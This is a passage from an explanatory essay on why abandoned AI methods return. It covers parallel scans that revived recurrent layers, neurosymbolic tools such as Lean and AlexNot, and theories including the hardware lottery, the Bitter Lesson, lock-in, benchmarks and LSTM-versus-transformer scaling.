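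An LSTM cannot process all the steps of a text at once because its gates at each step depend on its output from the previous step. A GPU can process many texts side by side, but it still has to go through each one in order. This delay alone made LSTMs impractical for long texts, and researchers have since measured how much more training compute they need than transformers.

Attention takes more computation and memory as a text gets longer. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about half a million comparisons, and a text of a million tokens requires about 500 billion. A transformer also has to store information about every earlier token while generating text. A recurrent network needs the same amount of memory after a million tokens as after ten, which became more attractive as people began to give LLMs whole books and software projects.

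### How to run a recurrence in parallel

Recurrent networks became practical again once researchers stopped the gates from depending on the previous state. For one number in the state, the update is then

*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

where *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ depend only on the current item. A GPU can calculate all the *a*s and *b*s at once. The updates still seem to need a fixed order, but they do not.

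Suppose *a* is always 0.5, the values of *b* are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the state starts at 0. Working in sequence takes four steps:

- *h*₁ = 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 1
- *h*₂ = 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5
- *h*₃ = 0.5 × 2.5 + 3 = 4.25
- *h*₄ = 0.5 × 4.25 + 4 = 6.125

Two steps in a row are equivalent to one step of the same form:

*h*₂ = *a*₂(*a*₁*h*₀ + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*a*₂*a*₁)*h*₀ + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

The combined step multiplies by *a*₂*a*₁ and adds *a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂. So the four steps can be worked out in pairs:

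- Steps 1 and 2 together multiply by 0.25 and add 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5.
- Steps 3 and 4 together multiply by 0.25 and add 0.5 × 3 + 4 = 5.5.
- All four together multiply by 0.0625 and add 0.25 × 2.5 + 5.5 = 6.125.

The starting state is 0, so the result is 6.125 again. Neither pair depends on the other's result, so two processors can handle them at the same time, and the calculation takes two rounds instead of four. This works because combining steps is associative, so the grouping makes no difference. Three steps multiply by *a*₃*a*₂*a*₁ and add *a*₃*a*₂*b*₁ + *a*₃*b*₂ + *b*₃, whichever adjacent pair is combined first. Doubling the length of the text adds one round, so 4,096 steps can be combined in 12 rounds.

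This method, called a parallel scan, also computes the intermediate states required for training. For example, the combined result for steps 1 and 2 gives *h*₂ = 2.5, and one more step gives *h*₃.

The original LSTM cannot use this shortcut. Its gates depend on its previous output, so the multiplier for each step is unknown until the previous step is finished. As a result, no single pair of numbers can summarize two consecutive steps for every starting state.

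The parallel scans used when recurrence returned were not new. Guy Blelloch had described them for linear recurrences in 1990, and Martin and Cundy applied them to neural networks in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets over Sequence Length* (2017), the same year that transformers appeared. They estimated that a parallel scan needs about three times as much arithmetic as computing the steps in order, so it is faster only when enough processors share the work.

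Their experiments suggest why few people took it up at the time. The large gains came only on long sequences, so someone translating single sentences had no reason to switch. On sequences of 65,536 steps, their GPU program ran the recurrence up to about 40 times as fast as a sequential one, but on 16 steps it was more than ten times slower. When they trained whole networks, the gain in speed at 4,096 steps was at most 38 per cent, and one design was slightly slower.

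Martin and Cundy also used the method to train a modified LSTM on a test of very long memory. The network had to read 1,048,576 items and report the sign of the first one, and training took about ten hours. The LSTM's gates used a substitute for the network's real previous output. The substitute came from a simpler recurrent layer, which a parallel scan could calculate in advance.

### The minimal LSTM and GRU

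Feng and colleagues stripped the old designs down further in 2024. They removed the previous state from the gates of the LSTM and the GRU, along with some functions that limited the size of the numbers. They also removed the LSTM's output gate. Their minimal GRU, called minGRU, has a single gate *z*ₜ, which depends only on the current item:

*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ)*h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ *h̃*ₜ

On sequences of 512 items, minGRU completed a training step 175 times as fast as a GRU, and minLSTM 235 times as fast as an LSTM. At 4,096 items, both were more than 1,300 times as fast as the originals. These figures somewhat overstate the new versions' advantage, because the team wrote all four networks in ordinary PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, instead of using the library's highly optimised LSTM and GRU. The minimal versions also needed about 88 per cent more memory during training.

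The simpler gates did make each layer less capable. In one test, the networks had to copy certain items from a sequence and ignore the rest. minGRU was only 37 per cent accurate with one layer, but reached 97 per cent with two and 99.5 per cent with three. The second layer's gates receive the first layer's output, which already contains information about earlier items, so adding layers restores some of the information that the simplification removed from the gates.

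The team trained small networks to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. The test loss, which measures how badly a network predicts text it has not seen, was 1.548 for minGRU, 1.555 for minLSTM and 1.547 for a transformer. minGRU reached its loss in 575 training steps, while the transformer needed 2,000. The team tested only one small dataset and had only GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory. The results made recurrence worth studying again but could not show how it would perform in a large model.

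minGRU was also less new than its name suggests. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it is the same as a layer from Martin and Cundy's 2017 work, except that it leaves out one function.

### Recurrent layers in large models

Researchers also arrived at recurrence from the opposite direction, by trying to make attention cheaper. Ordinary attention compares the current token's query (a list of numbers that represents what the token is looking for) with the key of each earlier token, and uses the results to weight the tokens' values. Linear attention replaces this comparison with a simpler one, which makes it possible to add up the earlier tokens' contributions before the query arrives. The model only has to keep two running totals:

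*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *φ*(*k*ₜ)*v*ₜᵀ and *n*ₜ = *n*ₜ₋₁ + *φ*(*k*ₜ)

Here *k*ₜ is the token's key, *v*ₜ its value, and *φ* a fixed function. If each key and value has *d* numbers, *S* has *d*² numbers and *n* has *d*. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) therefore treats linear attention as a recurrent network whose state has *d*² + *d* numbers, or 16,512 when *d* = 128. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for each token, so with the same *d* it stores more than 16,512 numbers after 65 tokens and 256 million after a million tokens.

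Plain linear attention never forgets anything, so its totals become cluttered. Gated DeltaNet, a newer kind of layer, adds gates. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the update as

*S*ₜ = *α*ₜ(*I* − *β*ₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ)*S*ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ*k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

The gate *α*ₜ shrinks the whole memory, like the LSTM's forget gate. The layer then moves the value stored under the key *k*ₜ a fraction *β*ₜ of the way toward the new value. Suppose the stored value is 5, the new value is 7, and *β*ₜ is 0.5. If *α*ₜ is 1, so that nothing shrinks, the stored value becomes 6. Plain linear attention would add the two and store 12. The gates depend only on the current input, so the update has the form *h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ, with matrices in place of single numbers, and successive steps combine in the same way.

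A fixed-size memory cannot hold every detail of a long text, so large models keep some layers of ordinary attention. The Qwen Team tested this combination with three 28-layer models, each with 25 billion weights and trained on 480 billion tokens. One used ordinary attention in every layer. The other two used it in every fourth layer, and filled the rest with Gated DeltaNet in one model and attention limited to a window of 128 tokens in the other.

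| Design | Average on nine tests | MATH (mathematics) | EvalPlus (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention throughout | 49.87% | 49.40% | 51.01% |
| One layer in four, rest short-window attention | 51.15% | 45.48% | 52.12% |
| One layer in four, rest Gated DeltaNet | 53.81% | 53.98% | 49.71% |

On eight of the nine tests, the model with recurrent layers did better than the one that used ordinary attention throughout. This is good evidence that recurrent layers can do more than save money, although Alibaba's Qwen Team was testing its own design and reports only one model of each kind. The team also warns that the comparison does not show which part of the design caused each improvement.

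Other companies have adopted similar mixtures. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, listed eleven of the best-performing open models as of 22 September 2026. Five of them have recurrent layers:

| Model | Recurrent layers | Layers that look up individual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Three in four | One in four |
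| Qwen3.8-27B | Three in four | One in four |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Three in four | One in four |

None of the eleven models relies on recurrence alone. Three of the five that use it come from Alibaba, where Tan and colleagues also work, so the count makes recurrence look more widespread than it is. The list covers only open models, and closed ones such as GPT-6 Astra may or may not use it.

Tan and colleagues also traced 58 model releases since 2022 and found that mixed designs rose from none of the 6 released in 2022 and 2023 to 9 of 25 in 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 in 2026. These figures overstate the return of recurrence because they include models that only mix different kinds of attention.

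The benefits in the largest models are hard to isolate. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's own description of the model. Moonshot says training was about 2.5 times as efficient as for its predecessor, but *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that the company credits several changes together, including better training data.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tried recurrence and then dropped it. It built models that mixed linear and ordinary attention, then returned to ordinary attention throughout. Its latest model on the list, MiniMax-M3, mixes ordinary attention with a kind that uses only some of the earlier tokens.

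### Proof checkers and learned provers

Symbolic methods have returned mainly as tools that neural networks use. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that these methods are already central to developing the most advanced models. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

Mathematics is the clearest example. Lean is a language for writing proofs precisely enough for a program to check. The checker needs no training and accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, but it can't identify which steps are promising. A neural network can suggest likely steps, but it may assign high confidence to wrong ones. In AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, a network proposes steps and Lean checks them. Proofs that pass also provide reliable examples for further training, with no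 need for a person to mark them.

This deals with two problems of older symbolic AI. People no longer have to write down every hint about where to search, and the program no longer has to search blindly through a huge number of possible steps. Solvers for other kinds of problem can be used in a similar way. Marra and colleagues note that some can handle logical problems with millions of variables.

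The weak point is the connection between the network and the rules, because each symbol has to stand for the same thing in both. Marra and colleagues give the example of a driving system that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If the network labels pedestrians as red lights, the system still stops every time, so training doesn't reveal the mistake. But an ambulance using the same network may cross red lights, so it could drive into a pedestrian without breaking any of its rules. Proof checkers have a milder version of this problem. Lean can guarantee that a proof of a formal statement is correct, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

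In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, a survey for the 2026 AAAI conference, Belle and Marcus (2026) go further than Marra and colleagues by arguing that larger networks alone will not be enough and that neurosymbolic systems are the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with reliable reasoning. But they also call the field a "broad church", which makes their forecast easier to fulfil than it sounds, because almost any future system that uses a calculator or a database might qualify.

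### A program without neural networks

AlexNot is an attempt to see how far symbolic AI can get on its own. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) tested it on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's test. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. The task is to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can write the rules in advance the way the builders of expert systems did.

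AlexNot searches for the rule instead. It generates small programs and varies the better ones, favouring programs that are short and reproduce the examples with few errors. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search towards basic concepts such as movement and counting. A person can read the resulting program.

Case and Danger report a score of 13.33 per cent. They describe this as on par with the top three entries in the 2025 ARC Prize contest, all of which used neural networks. The scores that ARC Prize lists for that contest only partly support this:

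| Program | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks used |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, first in 2025 | 24.0% | Private |
| The ARChitects, second | 16.5% | Private |
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public |
| MindsAI, third | 12.6% | Private |

AlexNot's score is close to the third-placed entry's but only a little more than half the winner's. It also comes from public tasks, which its developers could study while building it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says the public and private tasks are similar enough for a score on one set to predict a score on the other. But this holds only if developers have not adjusted their program to the public tasks, deliberately or not.

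The contest entries ran on limited hardware, so they were not the strongest neural systems either. ARC Prize now tests the strongest ones, such as GPT-6 Astra, on the third version of ARC-AGI. Case and Danger offer only design sketches for that version.

AlexNot's low cost is more impressive than its score. Each task takes 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and costs $0.000035, compared with about $0.20 for the leading contest entries. AlexNot also did better than might have been expected a year earlier. When ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, LLMs on their own scored zero and systems trained to reason scored less than 10 per cent, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2025).

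AlexNot may be most useful when combined with neural networks. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC and scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, compared with NVARC's 24.0 per cent in the 2025 results. The two figures may come from different tasks, so the difference could exaggerate AlexNot's contribution. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They used Claude, Anthropic's LLM, to help with the code and the research.

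### Is the software around LLMs symbolic AI?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of purely neural AI, argues that symbolic AI has returned in the software that developers now wrap around LLMs. This software may let a model run programs, check its own answers or try again after a mistake. Marcus makes this claim in his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (o3 is an OpenAI model and Grok 4 is an xAI model).

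The obvious reply is that this is ordinary programming. Every program consists of explicit instructions, including the code that cropped AlexNet's training images, yet nobody calls AlexNet a symbolic system. If any conventional code around a network makes the whole system neurosymbolic, then purely neural AI has never existed and Marcus's claim could not be wrong.

Two systems for solving ARC puzzles help show which part of his claim is stronger. In the first, by Poetiq, GPT-5.2 writes a program for each puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how Poetiq's software runs that program, checks the result and has errors fixed. The rule for the puzzle is written as code that a person can read and a computer carries out exactly. This is symbolic AI in the traditional sense, even though a neural network wrote the code.

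Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, describes a program that works without such code. He switched from Python, a programming language, to plain English. Grok 4 writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. If none works perfectly, the program has Grok 4 revise the best five, then write another five that combine their strengths. The program set a record at the time. Berman may have changed other things along with the language, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from making many attempts and keeping the best.

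Marcus is therefore right about proof checkers and about programs that a model writes and runs, but wrong if he means that any loop of attempts and checks is symbolic AI. Even where he is right, the success of symbolic tools does not show that networks will always need them. A model trained on many records of programs being run might learn to predict the results well enough to stop using the tool.

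### When is a revived idea the same idea?

These disputes are hard to settle without a rule for when two ideas are the same. A revived idea can reasonably count as the same idea if it meets two conditions:

- The new system contains the mechanism that explained why the old one worked.
- The mechanism still does its job, so removing or replacing it costs the new system something it was meant to provide.

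Neither condition depends on names, people or hardware. Linnainmaa and Rumelhart's group used the same method for calculating corrections, although they worked separately and for different purposes. A larger or faster version of an idea is still the same idea.

One could object that the answer depends on how the idea is described. Attention counts as recurrence if recurrence just means "using information from earlier", but nothing has been revived if it means the exact equations of 1997. The first condition narrows the choice of description by requiring the mechanism that made the old system work. For the LSTM, that mechanism is a memory carried from step to step and controlled by learned gates.

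| System | Mechanism it shares with the old approach | Effect of removing or replacing it | Same idea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet layers | Memory of fixed size with learned gates | Average score 2.7 points lower with short-window attention | Yes, for the gated memory |
| Lean with a learned prover | Explicit rules applied step by step | No guarantee that a proof is correct | Yes, for checking proofs |
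| AlexNot | Search through explicit programs | Nothing would be left | Yes |
| Poetiq's solver | Explicit program for each puzzle | Unclear, since Berman's solver does without one | Probably |
| Berman's loop of attempts | None beyond ordinary programming | Probably a lower score | No |

The LSTM's gated memory is in use again, but two other parts of its design are not. The gates no longer depend on the previous state, a change that made parallel training possible. The recurrent memory is also no longer the only memory, because every model on Tan and colleagues' list can still look up individual tokens. Kimi K3 would give little support to someone who argued in 2016 that a good enough LSTM was all that language processing needed.

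Symbolic AI has come back in a similarly reduced form. Lean applies explicit rules as strictly as any program of the 1970s, but symbolic researchers of that time also expected people to supply the knowledge that guides the search. In AlphaProof, which uses Lean, a neural network learns that knowledge. Proof checkers were never completely abandoned either. Specialists in mathematics and software verification kept improving them while most AI researchers worked on neural networks, so AI developers could adopt a working tool instead of rebuilding one.

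AlexNot is much closer to the old approach, since people wrote its pattern detectors and it has no trained network. But two authors with an inexpensive program are hardly a renewed commitment to purely symbolic AI, and they say they do not want one.

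## What decides whether a dropped idea returns?

Explanations for why dropped ideas do or don't return include better-suited hardware, cheaper computation, a rival approach's head start, and how a field measures success. Each fits some cases. Experiments on the LSTM, which the transformer displaced after 2017, help distinguish between these explanations.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time rather than because it is better than its rivals. An idea can fail because just one of the several conditions it needs is missing.

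Hooker's earliest example is Charles Babbage, who in 1837 designed a mechanical computer that could in theory carry out any calculation. He never built it, partly because he struggled to make the components precisely enough. Hooker sees no continuous path from Babbage's work to modern computers. Engineers rediscovered memory, stored programs and conditional branching a century later, when they had vacuum tubes to test them with.

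Her main example is neural networks. An ordinary processor fetches data from memory through a single channel, which makes it slow at multiplying the large grids of numbers in a network. Researchers were asking for parallel machines by the early 1980s, but chip makers had little reason to build them, since the next generation of general-purpose chips would soon overtake a specialised design. Most of the parallel computers that did appear, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, suited Lisp and Prolog, the languages of symbolic AI. A few neural network chips followed in the 1990s, but they had too few customers to pay for repeated redesigns. GPUs had enough customers because people bought them for video games.

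Software mattered too. According to Hooker, students of symbolic AI had two convenient programming languages, while neural network researchers had none until Matlab appeared in 1992.

Hooker thinks specialised chips now make it more expensive to try different approaches. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop. It pays off only if people use it for more than three years, so designers optimise for methods that already have commercial users. She gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 computer vision design meant to correct weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's AI chips. Nobody knows whether they would have become important on other hardware, and Hooker does not claim that they would.

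In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) of Google DeepMind similarly fears that chips built around transformers could sideline alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage instead of writing it one token at a time. He would accept slightly less efficient chips if they included a flexible part that could run unfamiliar methods. But he points out that the hardware lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on whatever works with existing machines.

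The hardware explanation fits neural networks well, although AlexNet needed a large labelled dataset as well as GPUs. It does not fit expert systems, because companies abandoned them even though they could buy Lisp machines designed for such programs. Researchers can also sometimes change an idea to suit existing chips instead of waiting for the right machine, as they did with recurrence.

Hooker's claim is also difficult to test. Showing that an idea lost because of hardware requires knowing how it would have done on different hardware, which she accepts is hard to model.

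### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, puts more weight on the amount of computation than on the type of machine. He thinks AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into programs, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from an opposing approach that used far more computation for search or learning.

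In his view, researchers make this mistake because they plan as if their computing power were fixed. It nearly is over a single project, but over a slightly longer period computation becomes much cheaper, and a method that can use more of it overtakes one that can't.

The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search. Many computer chess researchers had spent years encoding human understanding of the game, and Sutton says they took the defeat badly. About 20 years later, a program succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games it played against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

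These examples don't favour connectionism over symbolic AI. Search has been part of symbolic AI from the beginning, and Sutton names it and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He expects knowledge that people put in by hand to fail. The disappointing results of Cyc fit this expectation, and so does the return of symbolic methods in AlphaProof, where a network has replaced the hand-written hints.

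Sutton's argument has two weaknesses as an explanation. He doesn't specify when a general method should win, so a supporter can always say that one losing today will win later. He also doesn't specify how much built-in knowledge is too much. He accepts that modern vision networks use convolution, which is itself built-in knowledge about images.

Hooker doubted in 2020 that adding computation would keep producing worthwhile gains. One vision network had 41.1 million weights, up from 21.8 million in its predecessor, but its accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 78.8 to 80 per cent. The LLMs built since then suggest that she was too pessimistic, although their developers improved the methods and data as well as increasing the scale.

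Sutton's essay also can't explain why transformers beat LSTMs. Both are general methods that learn from data and improve with more computation. To predict the winner, somebody would have had to measure how quickly each improves.

### Lock-in

Economists have a different explanation for why a field might stay with a worse option. Some technologies have increasing returns, meaning they become more valuable as more people use them. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, where a track width is more useful to a railway if connecting lines use it too. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that small chance events can then lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the most efficient.

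Suppose laboratories choose between methods A and B one at a time, in random order. Half work on problems that suit A, and half on problems that suit B. Each laboratory that chooses a method adds code, trained students and suppliers, which makes that method worth one point more to every later laboratory.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory whose work suits A | 10 + number already using A | 8 + number already using B |
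| Laboratory whose work suits B | 6 + number already using A | 12 + number already using B |

At first, each laboratory picks the method that suits its work. But if A gets seven users ahead, even a laboratory whose work suits B does better with A, and everyone chooses A from then on. B needs a lead of only three to win over laboratories whose work suits A. Until one method gets that far ahead, the next laboratory is equally likely to choose either, so A has a 30 per cent chance of taking over the field, even though the average laboratory would be two points better off if everyone used B.

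Once 100 laboratories use approach A and none uses approach B, a newcomer whose work suits B would get 106 points by choosing A or 12 by choosing B. The laboratories would gain if they all switched to B together, but none would gain by switching first.

The best-known example comes from David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). According to AcaWiki's summary, David argues that the QWERTY keyboard beat better layouts such as Dvorak because the spread of touch typing locked it in.

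Critics dispute both the QWERTY example and how often such cases occur. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) accepts that the past influences the future but rejects the stronger claim that it traps people in choices that no longer make sense. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case of participants staying with an inferior product. These experiments can't reproduce decades of trained typists, so they are limited evidence about keyboards. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) found that QWERTY was close to the best available solution to a serious but temporary problem its designers faced in 1873, which would mean it was a good choice that stayed in use after the problem had passed.

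No entrenched approach in AI has lasted indefinitely, and both symbolic AI and the LSTM eventually lost their lead. The same can happen in the example, where a new method worth 120 points would draw every newcomer away from A, even if it had no users of its own. A head start therefore protects a worse method only until a rival's advantage outweighs it.

Reaching that point may take a long time, because the rival has to improve with very little money. Researchers could keep working on neural networks before 2012 because a few institutions paid them to. A small experiment with an unfashionable method also costs a laboratory much less than changing its track costs a railway.

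### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared task with a standard dataset and a score, such as the annual ImageNet contest. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) used interviews, archives and publication counts to study how benchmarks changed AI research.

One account traces the practice to Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA. In 1985 Sears had a small budget for speech recognition and wanted to see what the money was buying. He proposed a competition in which the grant would go to whichever program was most accurate on recordings that were new to it, and all competitors would have to share their methods.

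The first contest took place in 1987 between a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon and a hidden Markov model from BBN Technologies. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of unobserved states, such as individual sounds, and learns from recordings how likely each is to follow another. To everyone's surprise, the hidden Markov model won narrowly, and it won decisively the next year against a larger field. (Sutton places the contest won by statistical methods in the 1970s.) Hidden Markov models had been around since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", largely because researchers lacked the computers and data to train them well.

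DARPA's benchmark helped a neglected idea. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also credits DARPA's contests with helping to move AI from symbolic methods to machine learning. ImageNet similarly helped neural networks. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma and might have taken many more years to win acceptance without such benchmarks.

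Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks later narrowed the field. In the 1990s and 2000s, decision trees, Bayesian networks, SVMs and neural networks were all reasonably competitive in accuracy, so researchers could also choose between them on other grounds. Papers often had graphs of accuracy against the number of training examples, which encouraged methods that learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these graphs. After 2013, the number of publications on deep learning rose sharply, while the number on other methods stayed flat.

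If a researcher needs a record score to publish in a leading venue, the safest plan is to start with the method that holds the record and change it slightly. Companies had a similar reason to stay with deep learning. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement, but nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. By 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI, while the US government was spending a little over $6 billion.

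Koch and Peterson have good evidence for the narrowing but weaker evidence that benchmarks caused it. AlexNet's lead would have attracted researchers under almost any system of evaluation. The number of publications on the other methods also stayed steady, though their share of a growing field shrank, and Koch and Peterson say that millions of people still use these methods. The publication data end in 2018, before recurrent layers returned, partly by scoring well on benchmarks.

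A benchmark can also rank methods wrongly. *Position* (2026) cites research on a "benchmark lottery", in which the ranking of methods depends more on the choice of test than on the methods. Chance differences between training runs can be larger than the improvement a paper reports. Even a reliable benchmark compares methods at the scale feasible at the time, and their ranking may change at a larger scale.

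### How the transformer's lead grows with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured the size of this effect for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods had cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000.

They started with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a system with an older version to see how much the newer part helps. Their test model was a small transformer with 3.6 million weights. They measured how much training compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 when predicting text it had not seen.

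| Newer part | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each main operation instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight, instead of a simpler one | 1.67 times |
| A newer way to represent the order of the tokens | 1.44 times |
| A newer function for calculating a unit's output | 1.17 times |
| A different schedule for reducing the learning rate | Less than 1.05 times |

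These gains are far too small to explain a factor of 22,000, and their combined effect is smaller than their separate effects imply. When the team replaced four parts at once to recreate an early transformer, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33. Multiplying the separate results would have predicted 3.55.

Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do much worse than it did in its own car because the other parts don't suit it. Anyone who tests a dropped idea in a current system may underrate it for the same reason.

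The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. Both kinds learned from the same collection of web text, and the team tuned the learning rate for each. No model can predict text perfectly, so the team subtracted 1.9 from every loss as the part that no amount of training could remove. The best results for each amount of compute *C*, counted in FLOP, then followed simple curves:

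transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

Here *L* is the loss. Ten times as much compute reduces the removable part of the loss by 19 per cent for a transformer and 14 per cent for an LSTM, so the LSTM falls further behind as the target gets harder. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the removable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. According to the two curves, this multiple nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute goes up by a factor of ten.

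On these curves, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the compute developers used in 2017, and even an early transformer would have a 352-fold advantage at 2023 levels. The advantage from most later improvements doesn't grow with compute in this way. The recreated early transformer had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern one's.

The other change that mattered more at larger scales was in how researchers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers recommended using most of any increase in compute for larger models. In 2022 others found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. The team estimates that this change produced a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute. Altogether, the team could account for a 3,360-fold gain.

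The figures for 2017 and 2023 are much less certain than those for small models. If the difference between the exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The figure of 7.9 also depends on the fitted curves. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 5.9.

A fair comparison is also difficult because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. One group found settings that let a simpler training method almost match Adam (the method on which AdamW is based) on transformers, although researchers had long believed the simpler method was inherently worse. When researchers abandon an approach, they also stop tuning it, so a later comparison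 may exaggerate how bad it is. Gundlach and colleagues also left out newer versions of the LSTM, so their results don't apply to the recurrent layers in today's large models.

Even so, these experiments help separate Hooker's explanation from Sutton's. The team counted arithmetic operations, not time. GPUs suit transformers much better than LSTMs, but that doesn't change the number of operations. If the results are roughly right, LSTMs would have lost at large scales even on a chip designed for them, because they learn less from each operation. The hardware lottery can't be the whole reason they lost, although their slowness on GPUs surely made it happen sooner. Lock-in doesn't explain it either, because the LSTM was the established method.

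### Why a good idea can look useless

An idea's value therefore depends partly on how much compute people have to run it. If the two curves held at very small amounts of compute, they would cross at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, and the LSTM would be the better choice below that point. The team tested nothing that small, so this is only an illustration. But a researcher with so little compute would have had no reason to prefer a transformer, and an experiment showing that the LSTM did better would have been correct.

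Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may make small models worse but large ones better. A researcher who tried such a method on a small model would sensibly drop it, and it could look useless for decades, then become valuable without anyone changing it. Something like this happened to backpropagation and hidden Markov models, which both needed more data and faster computers than their inventors had.

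More compute can also lead developers to drop an idea. Nobody refuted the LSTM, and a 1997 LSTM works as well today as it ever did. It lost most of its value because developers could afford more compute, and the transformer made better use of the extra compute.

This suggests that testing a dropped idea at several model sizes is a better way to judge it than its score on a single benchmark. Such tests show how fast the idea improves with size, which matters more in the long run than how good it is at the start. But people who can't train very large models won't see an advantage that appears only in those models, so Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

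### Ideas that never came back

Successful revivals make it seem that dropped ideas return more often than they do. Historians write about backpropagation because it became important, but hardly anyone writes about a learning rule from 1974 that failed and was never revived.

We don't know what share of dropped ideas return, because nobody has a reliable count of the ideas AI researchers have dropped. If ten ideas had been revived, for example, that would be half of them if researchers had dropped 20, but only one in 200 if they had dropped 2,000.

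W. Brian Arthur's own work on lock-in is an example of the problem. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected his original 1983 paper over six years, and it now has more than 12,000 citations. People retell this story because the paper eventually succeeded. We can't tell from it how many of the other papers those journals rejected deserved the same success.

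The number of dropped ideas that have returned depends on when someone counts them. In 1980, neural networks would have been listed among those that had not. Some ideas that look dead now may also come back when computers are faster or datasets larger, and a count made today would miss them. The count also depends on what qualifies as the same idea. Someone who calls any system that repeatedly tries something and checks the result symbolic AI will find many more revivals than someone who reserves the term for systems with explicit rules.

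Studies of papers that gain recognition late, sometimes called "sleeping beauties", can start from all the papers in a database, but they may not solve this problem. They track citations to papers, and an idea can return without its paper. The earliest papers on backpropagation, for example, could have stayed obscure while the method spread. Most papers that nobody cites also contain no idea worth reviving, so the rate at which papers are rediscovered is a poor guide to the rate at which serious research approaches return.

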